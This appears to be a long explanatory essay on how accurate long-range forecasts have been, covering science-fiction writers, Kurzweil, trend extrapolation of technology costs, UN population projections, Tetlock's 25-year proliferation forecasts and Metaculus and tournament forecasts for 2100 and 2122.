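The best-known argument about the general record of futurists began with Holden Karnofsky's essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and critics replied that people who make such long-range claims are usually wrong. To test that reply, he asked a research firm, Arb Research, to score forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. They were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts, which reduced the survivorship problem.

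Arb collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, extracted the predictions and marked each one correct, incorrect or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). It also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages in the fifth column leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, as Karnofsky does, while those in the sixth count them as failures.

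| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate with ambiguous cases as failures | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also thought road traffic would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. He had also expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein made two contradictory predictions about the common cold, one of which had to be right. In one place he wrote that people would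 still be looking for a cure, and in another that they would have conquered it.

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. He calls the three mediocre as a group but not hopeless. He says there is no clear benchmark for a good score, so readers have to look at the predictions and judge their difficulty for themselves. Most of the predictions had no date. Arb gave these the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so "at least 30 years ahead" is often an estimate.

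A programmer who reviewed well-known futurists' records on his blog reached a much harsher verdict. He argues that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb marked some passages correct that made no checkable claim. For example, Arb gave a score of unambiguously right to a series of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable to be interesting. The blogger would not have scored the passage, because no later event could have made it false.

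For his own review, the blogger took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists, to avoid choosing people by their results, and read their predictions exactly as written. The best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, got about 10 per cent right, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent. People who wrote about an industry they knew from the inside did better. One software engineer's 2004 predictions about computing were about half right. But this comparison is much weaker than the rest of the review, because the blogger remembered these people for having been right, and most of the engineer's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead.

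Karnofsky and the blogger disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being roughly right, and Arb's scores for Asimov and Clarke suggest that they can, whereas the blogger asks whether a reader should believe a futurist's statement as written, and his scores suggest not. Anyone who uses these records as a base rate for a new forecast has to choose the score that matches how people will judge the new one. The stricter scores are the right base rate for a precise statement about 2126 that a stranger will mark true or false.

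They also disagree about whether modern forecasters should do better. Karnofsky points out that the novelists were guessing casually, whereas recent forecasts of advanced AI draw on expert surveys, long reports and training in calibration. The blogger replies that stating a probability does not help if it rests on a number that nobody understands well. Neither can settle this from the old record, because the modern forecasts cannot be scored yet.

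### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

Scorers disagree most about Kurzweil's predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counts 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marks 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", which together make up 86 per cent, and marks 17 partially correct and three wrong.

He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, and argues that this is fair because the book made its predictions by decade. The allowance is defensible, since a ten-year forecast would also get three years' grace under the test used by Fye and colleagues. The allowance affects only 12 predictions. Most of the disagreement is about the 115 that he calls entirely correct.

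Kurzweil predicted, for example, that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as true because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore small music players pinned to their blouses. He made a very similar prediction that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. The blogger marks this one wrong because only the book-sized computers had come true, and Kurzweil had written "and", not "or".

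Kurzweil defends his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye by saying that some military units had them, that companies in Japan were already producing them, and that he never said they would be common. The blogger rejects this kind of defence for a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses. Pilots already had head-mounted displays when Kurzweil wrote the book, so if limited use is enough, the prediction was true before he made it.

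Their third disagreement is over Kurzweil's prediction of telephones that translate speech. He concedes that none were on sale in June 2009, but points out that translation apps were popular on several kinds of phone by December. The blogger says speech translation was still basically hopeless in 2010. Both may be right, because the prediction did not say how well the translation had to work.

Scorers disagree on how many predictions the book contains. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives an earlier count by Kurzweil himself, who listed 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. Armstrong's volunteers worked from a list of 172. Karnofsky reports that they marked about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false, a far lower success rate than either of Kurzweil's own figures. But few people took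 part, and only one besides Armstrong rated more than half the list.

A second volunteer assessment, in 2020, covered Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from the same book. The results were much worse. Karnofsky reports that 52 per cent of the predictions were flatly false and that true or weakly true ones were outnumbered by almost three to one. The method of averaging matters here too. About 12 per cent of the individual ratings were "true", but averaging the ratings for each prediction first leaves only three of 105 predictions that round to "true", because a prediction needs wide agreement among raters to do so.

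The blogger found that 4 of the 59 Kurzweil predictions he could rate were correct, or 7 per cent. This does not directly contradict the 86 per cent, because he used a Wikipedia list of predictions with deadlines from 1985 to 2019. Several of the successful predictions were also safe, such as the one that there would be no global economic collapse. About half of the 2009 predictions were probably at least roughly true. That would be a respectable record for bold claims, but many of them were not bold, and Kurzweil presents the book's underlying trends as highly predictable.

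Another futurist has, like Kurzweil, rated his own forecasts highly. Years before 2025, *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist's blog post, rated 66 per cent of his organisation's forecasts for that year correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct. Self-scoring has some value because the forecaster knows best what he meant, but a reader in 2126 will have to judge a forecast by its wording alone.

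### Why old forecasts teach so little

In his 2019 report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser asked how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and concluded that he could learn very little from past exercises. He paid the team behind the study by Fye and colleagues to carry out a new one on long-range forecasts, but he advises readers not to draw major conclusions from it, partly because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This leads to odd verdicts on statements that weren't about timing.

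Vague wording is the first of his seven reasons. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no accuracy given for "reliable". Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources the scorers found had figures only for other years, so the scorers had to guess.

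Scores are also hard to interpret because forecasters rarely said how confident they were. A success rate of 50 per cent shows good calibration if they gave their claims even odds, but severe overconfidence if they were nearly certain. Scorers also seldom have a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, so they cannot tell whether a high score reflects skill or easy questions.

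A small study that Kott and Perconti cite shows how a baseline helps in scoring forecasts. In 1981 researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and forecast that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts, or 72 per cent, were right. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something. But chance is a weak baseline. Assuming that current practice would continue might also have beaten it, but nobody recorded what that assumption would have predicted for each development.

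Muehlhauser also doubts that most forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since even the most prominent studies seem to have had no plan to check their forecasts later. Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, so it is hard to tell which methods caused the better results. Old forecasting exercises may also differ too much from new ones to be a guide. He thinks Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political and economic forecasts avoids most of these problems, but its questions were not mainly about technology.

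These objections weaken the favourable and unfavourable results equally. They do not show that long-range forecasting is impossible, and Muehlhauser responded by continuing to make forecasts with stated probabilities so that somebody could score them properly later.

### Technologies that nobody forecast

Like the score for Watkins's list, these scores ignore what the forecasters left out. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. An average of 0.76 on 81 statements is equivalent to about 62 correct forecasts. That would be remarkably complete coverage if armies had acquired 80 important new technologies by 2020, but if they had acquired 300, the forecasters would have missed about four fifths of them and still scored 0.76.

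It is hard to establish that nobody foresaw a technology. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* lists home computers, the web and antibiotics as things futurists failed to predict at all, and considers this worse than predicting too much. Another replies that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" described networked home computers and something like a search engine. A third says that magazines published so much science fiction that some story will fit almost any invention. Serious forecasts can also match a technology only in part. Kahn and Wiener's list included cheap communication for homes and businesses, which resembles the network that carries the web, but not the web itself.

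In a better test, people who had not seen the old forecasts would list the most important technologies of the target year, and a scorer would then check how many of them appeared in forecasts that decision-makers had taken seriously at the time. The technologies would also need weights, because some omissions are more harmful than others. Kott and Perconti warn that a country that fails to foresee one critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise, however many of its other forecasts were right.

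## Extrapolating trends and how the error grows

Richard Albright credited the success of computing forecasts to steady trends in the cost and power of the equipment. Extrapolation means assuming that such a trend will continue and calculating its value at a later date. Its main advantage over expert judgement is that anyone can repeat the calculation on old data and measure how large the errors would have been.

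### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for a more general pattern, in which a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year. The percentage varies widely. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put it at about 10 per cent a year for solar modules since 1980 and about 39 per cent a year for transistors over a 38-year record. Some products have no such trend. Coal, for example, cost about as much in 2015 as in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

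Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, links cost to production experience instead of time. Each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles, the cost per unit falls by a constant percentage.

If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, the two laws fit the same prices equally well. For example, if a product gets 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling and cumulative production doubles every two years, its cost falls by a steady 10.6 per cent a year, which also fits Moore's law. But the laws' forecasts for a century ahead can differ greatly if that growth slows. If cumulative production keeps doubling every two years, there will be 50 more doublings and the product will become 70,000 times cheaper. If annual production stays at its current level, there will be only about five more doublings, and the cost will fall by about two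 thirds. Few products could go through 50 doublings, which would multiply their cumulative production by about 10¹⁵, and transistors have done so only by shrinking.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested both laws on 51 products and technologies and found that they performed about equally well, because cumulative production had mostly grown at a steady rate. The test used actual later production figures for the Wright's law forecasts, whereas someone using the law for 2126 would also have to forecast a century of production. It is also unclear how much production lowers costs, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

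### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond worked with the logarithm of cost, which falls in a straight line when cost falls by a constant percentage each year. They modelled it as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The typical size of the shock, K, is 0.24 for transistors, so in a typical year the cost ends up about 27 per cent above or 21 per cent below what it would have been with drift alone.

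A more familiar method is to fit a straight line through all the past log prices, which treats every shock as temporary. If a shortage pushes the price of solar modules 20 per cent above the line this year, a forecaster using the line expects the whole 20 per cent to disappear. A forecaster using a random walk expects the shock to last, so she starts from the higher price and applies the drift from there. She estimates the drift by subtracting the first log price in the record from the last and dividing by the number of years between them.

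Two things can make her forecast wrong. One is the shocks that will hit the price between now and the target date. Each has variance K², and if they are independent their variances add up, so over a horizon of τ years they contribute τK². The other is her estimate of the drift, which is an average of m past yearly changes and therefore has variance K²/m. She applies the estimate τ times, once for every year of the forecast. This multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add. Dividing by K² makes technologies with large and small shocks comparable, and the expected squared error becomes

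(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The fraction in front is needed because K is also estimated from the same m changes. If the record is short and unusually quiet, the estimate of K is too small, and later errors look large in comparison. The fraction is 2 for five past changes and only 1.06 for 37.

The shock term, τ, grows in proportion to the horizon, while the trend term, τ²/m, grows with the square of the horizon. The two are equal when the horizon, τ, is as long as the record, m. A forecaster looking ahead to 2126 would need a hundred years of past changes to keep the error in the trend no larger than the error from future shocks. Most of the price records that Farmer and Lafond used cover fewer than 20 years.

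### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. For each technology, they used six consecutive years of prices to forecast the price in every later year on record, and repeated this from each possible starting year. The 53 technologies produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

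The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, probably because shocks are not independent. A price that falls unusually fast one year tends to fall fast the next year too. Farmer and Lafond added this correlation to the model and chose the strength that best matched the observed errors. The model therefore matches the overall size of the errors partly because it was fitted to them, although the growth of the error with the horizon is a real test. When they estimated the correlation directly from the price records, it was much lower, and too weak to explain the errors. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also showed some sign of bias, with progress tending to be slower than forecast.

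The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone making forecasts halfway through one of those records could not have known that the full record would show no significant improvement. This is a milder form of the same survivorship problem. The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the remaining 53 technologies are chemicals or metals.

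Farmer and Lafond also ran the test with horizons of up to 73 years and found little change in the results. But a 73-year hindcast needs 79 years of prices, and only one of the 53 records, for milk in the United States, is that long. The next longest records cover 40 years, which allows a horizon of 34. Every hindcast more than 34 years ahead therefore uses milk prices, which fell by about 2 per cent a year, and none reaches a hundred years.

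### A century of cheaper transistors

The transistor record shows what the formula implies over longer periods. It covers 38 years, so m, the number of yearly changes, is 37. The drift is −0.50 a year and K is 0.24. The last column of the table uses the correlation between shocks that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their hindcasts.

| Horizon | Central forecast: cost falls by a factor of | Share of variance from the trend term | Typical error factor, independent shocks | Typical error factor, correlated shocks |
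|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 150 | 21% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 years | 22,000 | 35% | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 37 years | 110 million | 50% | 8.4 | 18 |
| 100 years | 5 × 10²¹ | 73% | 116 | 670 |

A typical error factor of 2.4 means that the true cost could easily be 2.4 times higher or lower than the forecast. At ten years that is tolerable, because the forecast fall is much larger than the error. The forecast fall is also much larger than the error at a hundred years, but the method breaks down there because even the low end of the 95 per cent interval is absurdly large. With independent shocks, that interval runs from a fall in cost by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one of about 6 × 10²⁵.

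Suppose a dollar buys a billion transistors today. On the central forecast, it would buy about 5 × 10³⁰ in a century. If each transistor were a single silicon atom, a dollar's worth would weigh about 240 tonnes. Raw silicon costs a few dollars a kilogram, so the trend would have to end within about 75 years even if engineers could make a transistor from one atom and charged nothing for the work. Real transistors contain far more than one atom and need wiring and power, so the trend will end much sooner.

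A forecaster who follows Kurzweil would instead extend the trend in computing power per dollar, whatever replaces the transistor. This may well add decades to the trend, but a century of growth at a similar rate would still multiply computing power per dollar by a 22-digit number, and physics limits what any computer can do with a given amount of matter and energy.

### Structural breaks

The error formula assumes that the true drift never changes, so its trend term covers the risk that a forecaster has measured the trend badly, but not the risk that the trend will change. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their records contain several clear structural breaks, which they did not model separately. They argue that breaks are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts, since the hindcast errors already include their effects. The argument is a good one at horizons of up to 20 years, where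 they have plenty of data.

Extrapolating a trend is much less reliable over a century, because the trend has more time to break. If breaks occur at random, on average once every 40 years, the chance of at least one is 22 per cent over ten years and 92 per cent over a hundred. Farmer and Lafond also point out that if the drift varies over time, the squared error can grow faster than the square of the forecast's length, τ².

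Their solar forecast shows how misleading the formula becomes when it doesn't allow for breaks in the trend. They calculated a probability of about 5 per cent that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. If we extend the same calculation to 2113, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. The forecast fall in price is proportional to the horizon, while the error grows more slowly than that at first and never faster, so a fall in price seems more certain the further ahead we look. That extra certainty is unjustified, because it comes entirely from assuming that the trend will last.

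A break can also speed a trend up. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved at an increasing rate over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. So a forecaster who knows that a trend will break still doesn't know whether the result will be above or below the extrapolated line. Physical limits will eventually slow some trends, such as the fall in transistor costs, but an intelligence explosion could greatly speed up others before any limit matters.

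The method also needs a record of past prices, so it covers only technologies that already exist. Someone using it in 1926 could have forecast the price of milk or aluminium, but not of transistors, solar modules or DNA sequencing. Past prices can also become hard to compare when the product changes. Farmer and Lafond had no good way to adjust for the improvement in television sets, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product in any year. A price forecast for 2126 is more likely to make sense to readers in that year if it uses a stable unit such as the kilowatt-hour.

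### Why population is easier

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) calls population change far more predictable than economic or technological change, at least in the short and medium terms. This is because most of the people who will be alive in a few decades are alive now, including everyone who will be 30 or older in 2056. Demographers start from the number of people of each age and work forward year by year, adding births, subtracting deaths and allowing for migration between countries, rather than simply extending the trend in the total.

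Today's population is young, so the number of women of childbearing age will keep rising, from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. Even if women everywhere immediately began having just enough children to replace their own generation, the population would grow for several more decades. The United Nations attributes 79 per cent of the growth it projects up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum. Longer lives account for another 19 per cent. Fertility contributes almost nothing, because the global average is already 2.25 births per woman, close to the replacement level of 2.1.

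Some demographic shocks are also temporary, unlike the shocks in a random walk. Covid-19 cut global life expectancy from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the height of the pandemic, but by 2024 it had risen to 73.3.

Momentum fades, however, as people not yet born begin to have children, and the projections for 2100 have changed. The 2013 and 2019 editions both projected about 10.9 billion people, and in the 2019 edition the population was still growing at the end of the century. According to the data site Voronoi, the 2022 edition introduced a peak of about 10.4 billion in 2086. The 2024 edition, which is still the UN Population Division's flagship report, has a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion people in 2100. The projections fell mainly because women had fewer children than demographers expected, particularly in China.

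A revision of 700 million is only 6 per cent of the total. The estimated chance that the population will peak before 2100 changed much more, from about 30 per cent to 80 per cent in a decade. One such change is unremarkable and does not prove that the earlier figure was badly calibrated, though a long series of them would be a bad sign. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts from 30 per cent can reach 80 per cent in at most three cases out of eight, because otherwise the event would happen more than 30 per cent of the time.

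The interval around the population projection widens quickly after mid-century. In the 2022 edition, the 95 per cent interval was 9.4 to 10.0 billion for 2050 and 8.9 to 12.4 billion for 2100. The second interval is about six times as wide as the first, though its horizon is less than three times as long. The ends of the 2100 interval are still within 20 per cent of the central figure, whereas the 95 per cent interval for the cost of a transistor a century ahead extends more than a factor of 10,000 above and below the central forecast.

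The interval may still be too narrow, because it depends on the model that produced it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections* reports that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, projected about 8.8 billion people when the UN was projecting 10.9 billion. The institute's central estimate is slightly below the bottom of the interval that the UN published in 2022. Much of the difference between such projections comes from assumptions about fertility. The UN assumes that fertility will recover slightly in many countries where it is now very low, and data on people already alive cannot show whether this will happen.

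By 2126, almost everyone now alive will be dead, and the size of the population will depend on how many children several generations decide to have. If women average 1.8 births instead of 2.1, each generation is about 14 per cent smaller than the last, and after three generations it is 37 per cent smaller. If they average 2.4, it is 49 per cent larger after three generations. This is another example of the trend term, in which a small error in a rate grows with every generation the forecast covers.

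The UN's projections stop at 2100, although some demographers go further. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from an Austrian research institute, announces a study that projects the populations of 200 countries and territories to 2300. A vague claim about 2126, such as that more than five billion people will be alive, requires much less detail. Even if the population in 2100 were only 8.8 billion, it would have to shrink by 2.2 per cent a year for the next 26 years to fall below five billion. The UN expects China, which has some of the lowest fertility in the world, to lose more than half its people by 2100, a decline of only about 1 per cent a year. The claim is therefore very likely to be true if births and deaths stay roughly within their recorded range. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a singularity that ended badly for people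 could make it false, but the UN's interval does not account for these risks.

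## Expert and crowd forecasts for 2100 and 2122

Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend in nuclear wars or singularities, so they rely on their own judgement or a panel's. The longest direct test of that judgement covers 25 years. In his long-running study of political forecasts, mostly for one to five years ahead, Philip Tetlock found that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. He also asked a few longer-range questions, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022.

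### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts by 13 people questioned in 1988 and 34 questioned in 1997 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would officially declare nuclear weapons, and back this up with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change through secession, war or negotiation. Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists because they had worked or written on the subject. Nine counted as specialists on borders. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

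The study's main measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same team's reply to three commentators, added a second measure, the area under the curve (AUC).

AUC measures how well forecasters separate the events that happen from those that do not. A government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast for a country reached 30 per cent would have caught 82 per cent of the cases of proliferation, with false alarms in 4 per cent of the other cases. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Plotting the two percentages against each other for every threshold gives a curve, and AUC is the area beneath it. It equals the chance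 that a randomly chosen forecast for an event that happened is higher than a randomly chosen forecast for one that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not measure calibration, since a forecaster who halves all her probabilities keeps the same score.

| Forecasts | Brier, 5 years | Brier, 10 years | Brier, 25 years | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years |
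|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Proliferation, base rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Borders, base rate for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

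The base rates in the table were calculated with hindsight, so they are harder to beat than any base rate a forecaster could have used at the time. Even so, the proliferation specialists' error at 25 years was half that of the base rate. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and at 25 years both were only slightly better than the base rate.

Specialists and generalists were about equally well calibrated on proliferation, but the specialists were better at distinguishing countries that proliferated from those that did not. Averaged over both years, the specialists' 25-year forecasts were 71 per cent for Pakistan, 72 for North Korea and 75 for India, while the generalists gave all three between 51 and 54 per cent. The specialists gave Taiwan 1 per cent, compared with the generalists' 7.

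This is good evidence of skill, but there is very little of it. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The published significance tests make the result look more certain than it is, because they treat 126 combinations of country, year of questioning and horizon as separate cases, even though Pakistan and North Korea each appear six times.

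Iran also came close to acquiring the bomb. The specialists gave it a 52 per cent chance and the generalists 46 per cent, so the specialists' forecast was slightly worse, since Iran did not acquire one. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if it had, the specialists' overall lead grew a little. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having acquired the bomb, everyone's errors rose sharply and the lead shrank but did not disappear.

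### Why slow change helps forecasters

Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They wanted events that would happen in 5 to 25 per cent of cases over 25 years and whose causes researchers partly understood. Nobody could have named the American president 25 years ahead, but a country's nuclear status usually stays the same from one decade to the next. A forecaster who knows the present situation therefore knows most of the answer and only has to judge which few countries are likely to change.

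The form of the question also helps because, as in Kott and Perconti's study of military technology, the forecasters only had to judge what would happen by a given date, not in which year.

The team compares such forecasts with those of an engineer who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how quickly the risk builds up. If the risk is 1 per cent a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Adding the yearly risks gives 100 per cent, while barely adjusting for the longer period gives an answer close to 1 per cent. Most forecasters in the study raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. The proliferation specialists' forecasts came closest to the correct formula.

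The team fitted a curve to the growth of the forecast errors and extended it to longer horizons. On this projection, proliferation forecasts still beat a 50 per cent guess after a century, while border forecasts are no better than that guess soon after 50 years. If borders go on changing at the rate seen in the study, about 41 per cent of the listed cases will change within 50 years. A forecaster who knew only that figure would score 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 for a 50 per cent guess. The projection therefore implies that knowledge of particular borders will add nothing to accuracy by about 2050. But the curve is based on only three horizons from one period of history, and nobody has checked it beyond 25 years.

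### The commentators and the reply

The study contrasts "radical sceptics", who think long-range political forecasting is futile, with "meliorists", who think it works for some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues lean towards the meliorists but concede that they posed fairly easy questions in a calm period. They also doubt that either side has said what would change its mind, and suggest that each publish a bet in advance. Sceptics might expect specialists to have no advantage beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the usual scale of effect sizes, while meliorists might expect an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The actual advantage on proliferation was 0.4, which is four standard deviations from the sceptics' estimate but little more than one from the meliorists'.

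Three political scientists wrote commentaries, which the authors' reply summarises. Daniel Treisman argues that something is predictable only if its causes are regular. He says expertise therefore helps only with moderately regular processes, because everyone can predict very regular ones and nobody can predict very irregular ones. Building a bomb requires known steps and a government that wants to take them, whereas borders change for too many local reasons. He adds that a long horizon can sometimes make forecasting easier, since in his own research economic development predicts democracy better over long periods than over short ones.

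Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists did worse because they assumed, as many scholars did at the time, that states in a lawless world must eventually arm themselves. They therefore overlooked the domestic politics and sanctions that hold governments back. Tetlock and colleagues checked this against eight countries that would be long-run risks under that theory but did not become nuclear powers. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists for all of them except Germany and Iran. This fits her explanation, though the check came after the results were known.

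Paul Poast objects that a probability alone is of little use to a government, which needs conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of an Iranian bomb would change if the United States tightened or relaxed sanctions. The authors largely agree, and admit that they do not know how to close the gap between forecasts that can be scored and the ones governments need. The objection is stronger for forecasts of 2126, because a century leaves time for many more decisions that alter the outcome.

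### Metaculus on the year 2122

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter probabilities and build a track record. In late 2022 it asked its users to forecast 30 measures published by the statistics site Our World in Data for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023), an average of 19 people forecast each public question. Nearly 20 "Pro Forecasters", drawn from the most accurate 2 per cent of users, also answered 20 of the questions and explained their reasoning.

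The table gives some of the results for 2122. The population range comes from later versions of the Metaculus question *What will the world population be in the following years?*, which people can still update. The other entries come from the professionals in the original project.

| Subject | Forecast for 2122 | How AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Median 9.2 to 9.4 billion; middle half about 7 to 11.5 billion | As one possible cause of disaster |
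| People living on $10 a day or less | 44% chance of fewer than 500 million | It ends poverty, or enriches only a few |
| Cost of reading a human genome | Close to the cost of the energy used | AGI has existed for decades |
| Fastest supercomputer | One forecaster's base case: 10⁴² operations a second | It may overcome practical limits |
| Investment in AI companies | Highly speculative | "AI company" and "investment" may have lost their meaning |

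The crowd is much less certain about population than demographers are. The middle half of its forecast spans about 4.5 billion people, whereas the 95 per cent interval for 2100 in the United Nations' 2022 projections spans 3.5 billion. The professionals gave a 16 per cent chance that fewer than 500 million people would be alive.

That 16 per cent includes outcomes other than catastrophe, because Metaculus counted as human only those who could have children with a typical person of 2022, with no more medical help than was possible in 1900. If most people had changed their genes radically or moved their minds into computers, the count could fall below 500 million without anybody having died. For nearly all the other measures, Metaculus left out extinction and economic collapse, so the forecasts are too optimistic unless read as conditional on avoiding both.

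The professionals had no common view of AI across questions. When forecasting genome sequencing, they were confident that AGI would have existed for decades and greatly changed human life. When forecasting income, they mostly expected other countries to become about as advanced as Scandinavia is today. These expectations are compatible, but it would be odd if decades of AGI did so little for incomes. Many forecasters dealt with the problem by mixing scenarios. For poverty, they combined a continuation of current trends, a future in which AI ends poverty, and one in which AI's owners keep the gains. The median of such a mixture can fall between the scenarios, at a value nobody considers likely.

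Forecasters can check little over a century, and some of the published figures are inconsistent. Metaculus reports that some professionals expected income per head to grow by as much as 40 per cent a year through 2122, and equates this with 78,000 times today's output per person. But growth of 40 per cent a year for a century would multiply output per person by about 400 trillion, while a 78,000-fold rise needs only 12 per cent a year.

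Like any long extrapolation, the supercomputer forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. One professional considered growth rates of 1.53-fold a year, the average since 2011, and 1.74-fold, the average since 1993. Over a century, the higher rate gives a machine almost 400,000 times as fast as the lower one does. He then raised his 2122 forecast by another 18 powers of ten, about as much as the lower rate would add in the whole century.

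A few of the short-range answers can already be checked. The public forecast for world population in 2023 had a median of 8.05 billion and an upper quartile of 8.08 billion, but the figure Metaculus accepted was 8.09 billion. The difference probably arose because the United Nations revised its estimates, a risk the professionals had mentioned. The error is tiny, but it shows that even a one-year forecast of a stable quantity can miss because of how people measure it.

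One shorter-term forecast looks doubtful beside Tetlock's results. Some professionals thought Taiwan about 60 per cent likely to have nuclear weapons by 2032, provided that China kept threatening it and did not invade first. Of the suspected proliferators in Tetlock's study, about 12 per cent declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because Taiwan could borrow or buy weapons without declaring them. Even so, anyone who starts from the base rate would need strong evidence to reach 60 per cent within ten years. Metaculus concluded from the project that good forecasters do not always need detailed knowledge of the subject, but Tetlock's specialists did better on proliferation because they had such knowledge.

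### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on the risk of human catastrophe by 2100. The 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier short-range forecasting contests, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally worked in mixed teams in which each group tried to persuade the other. The table shows their final median probabilities.

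| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.4% | 3% |

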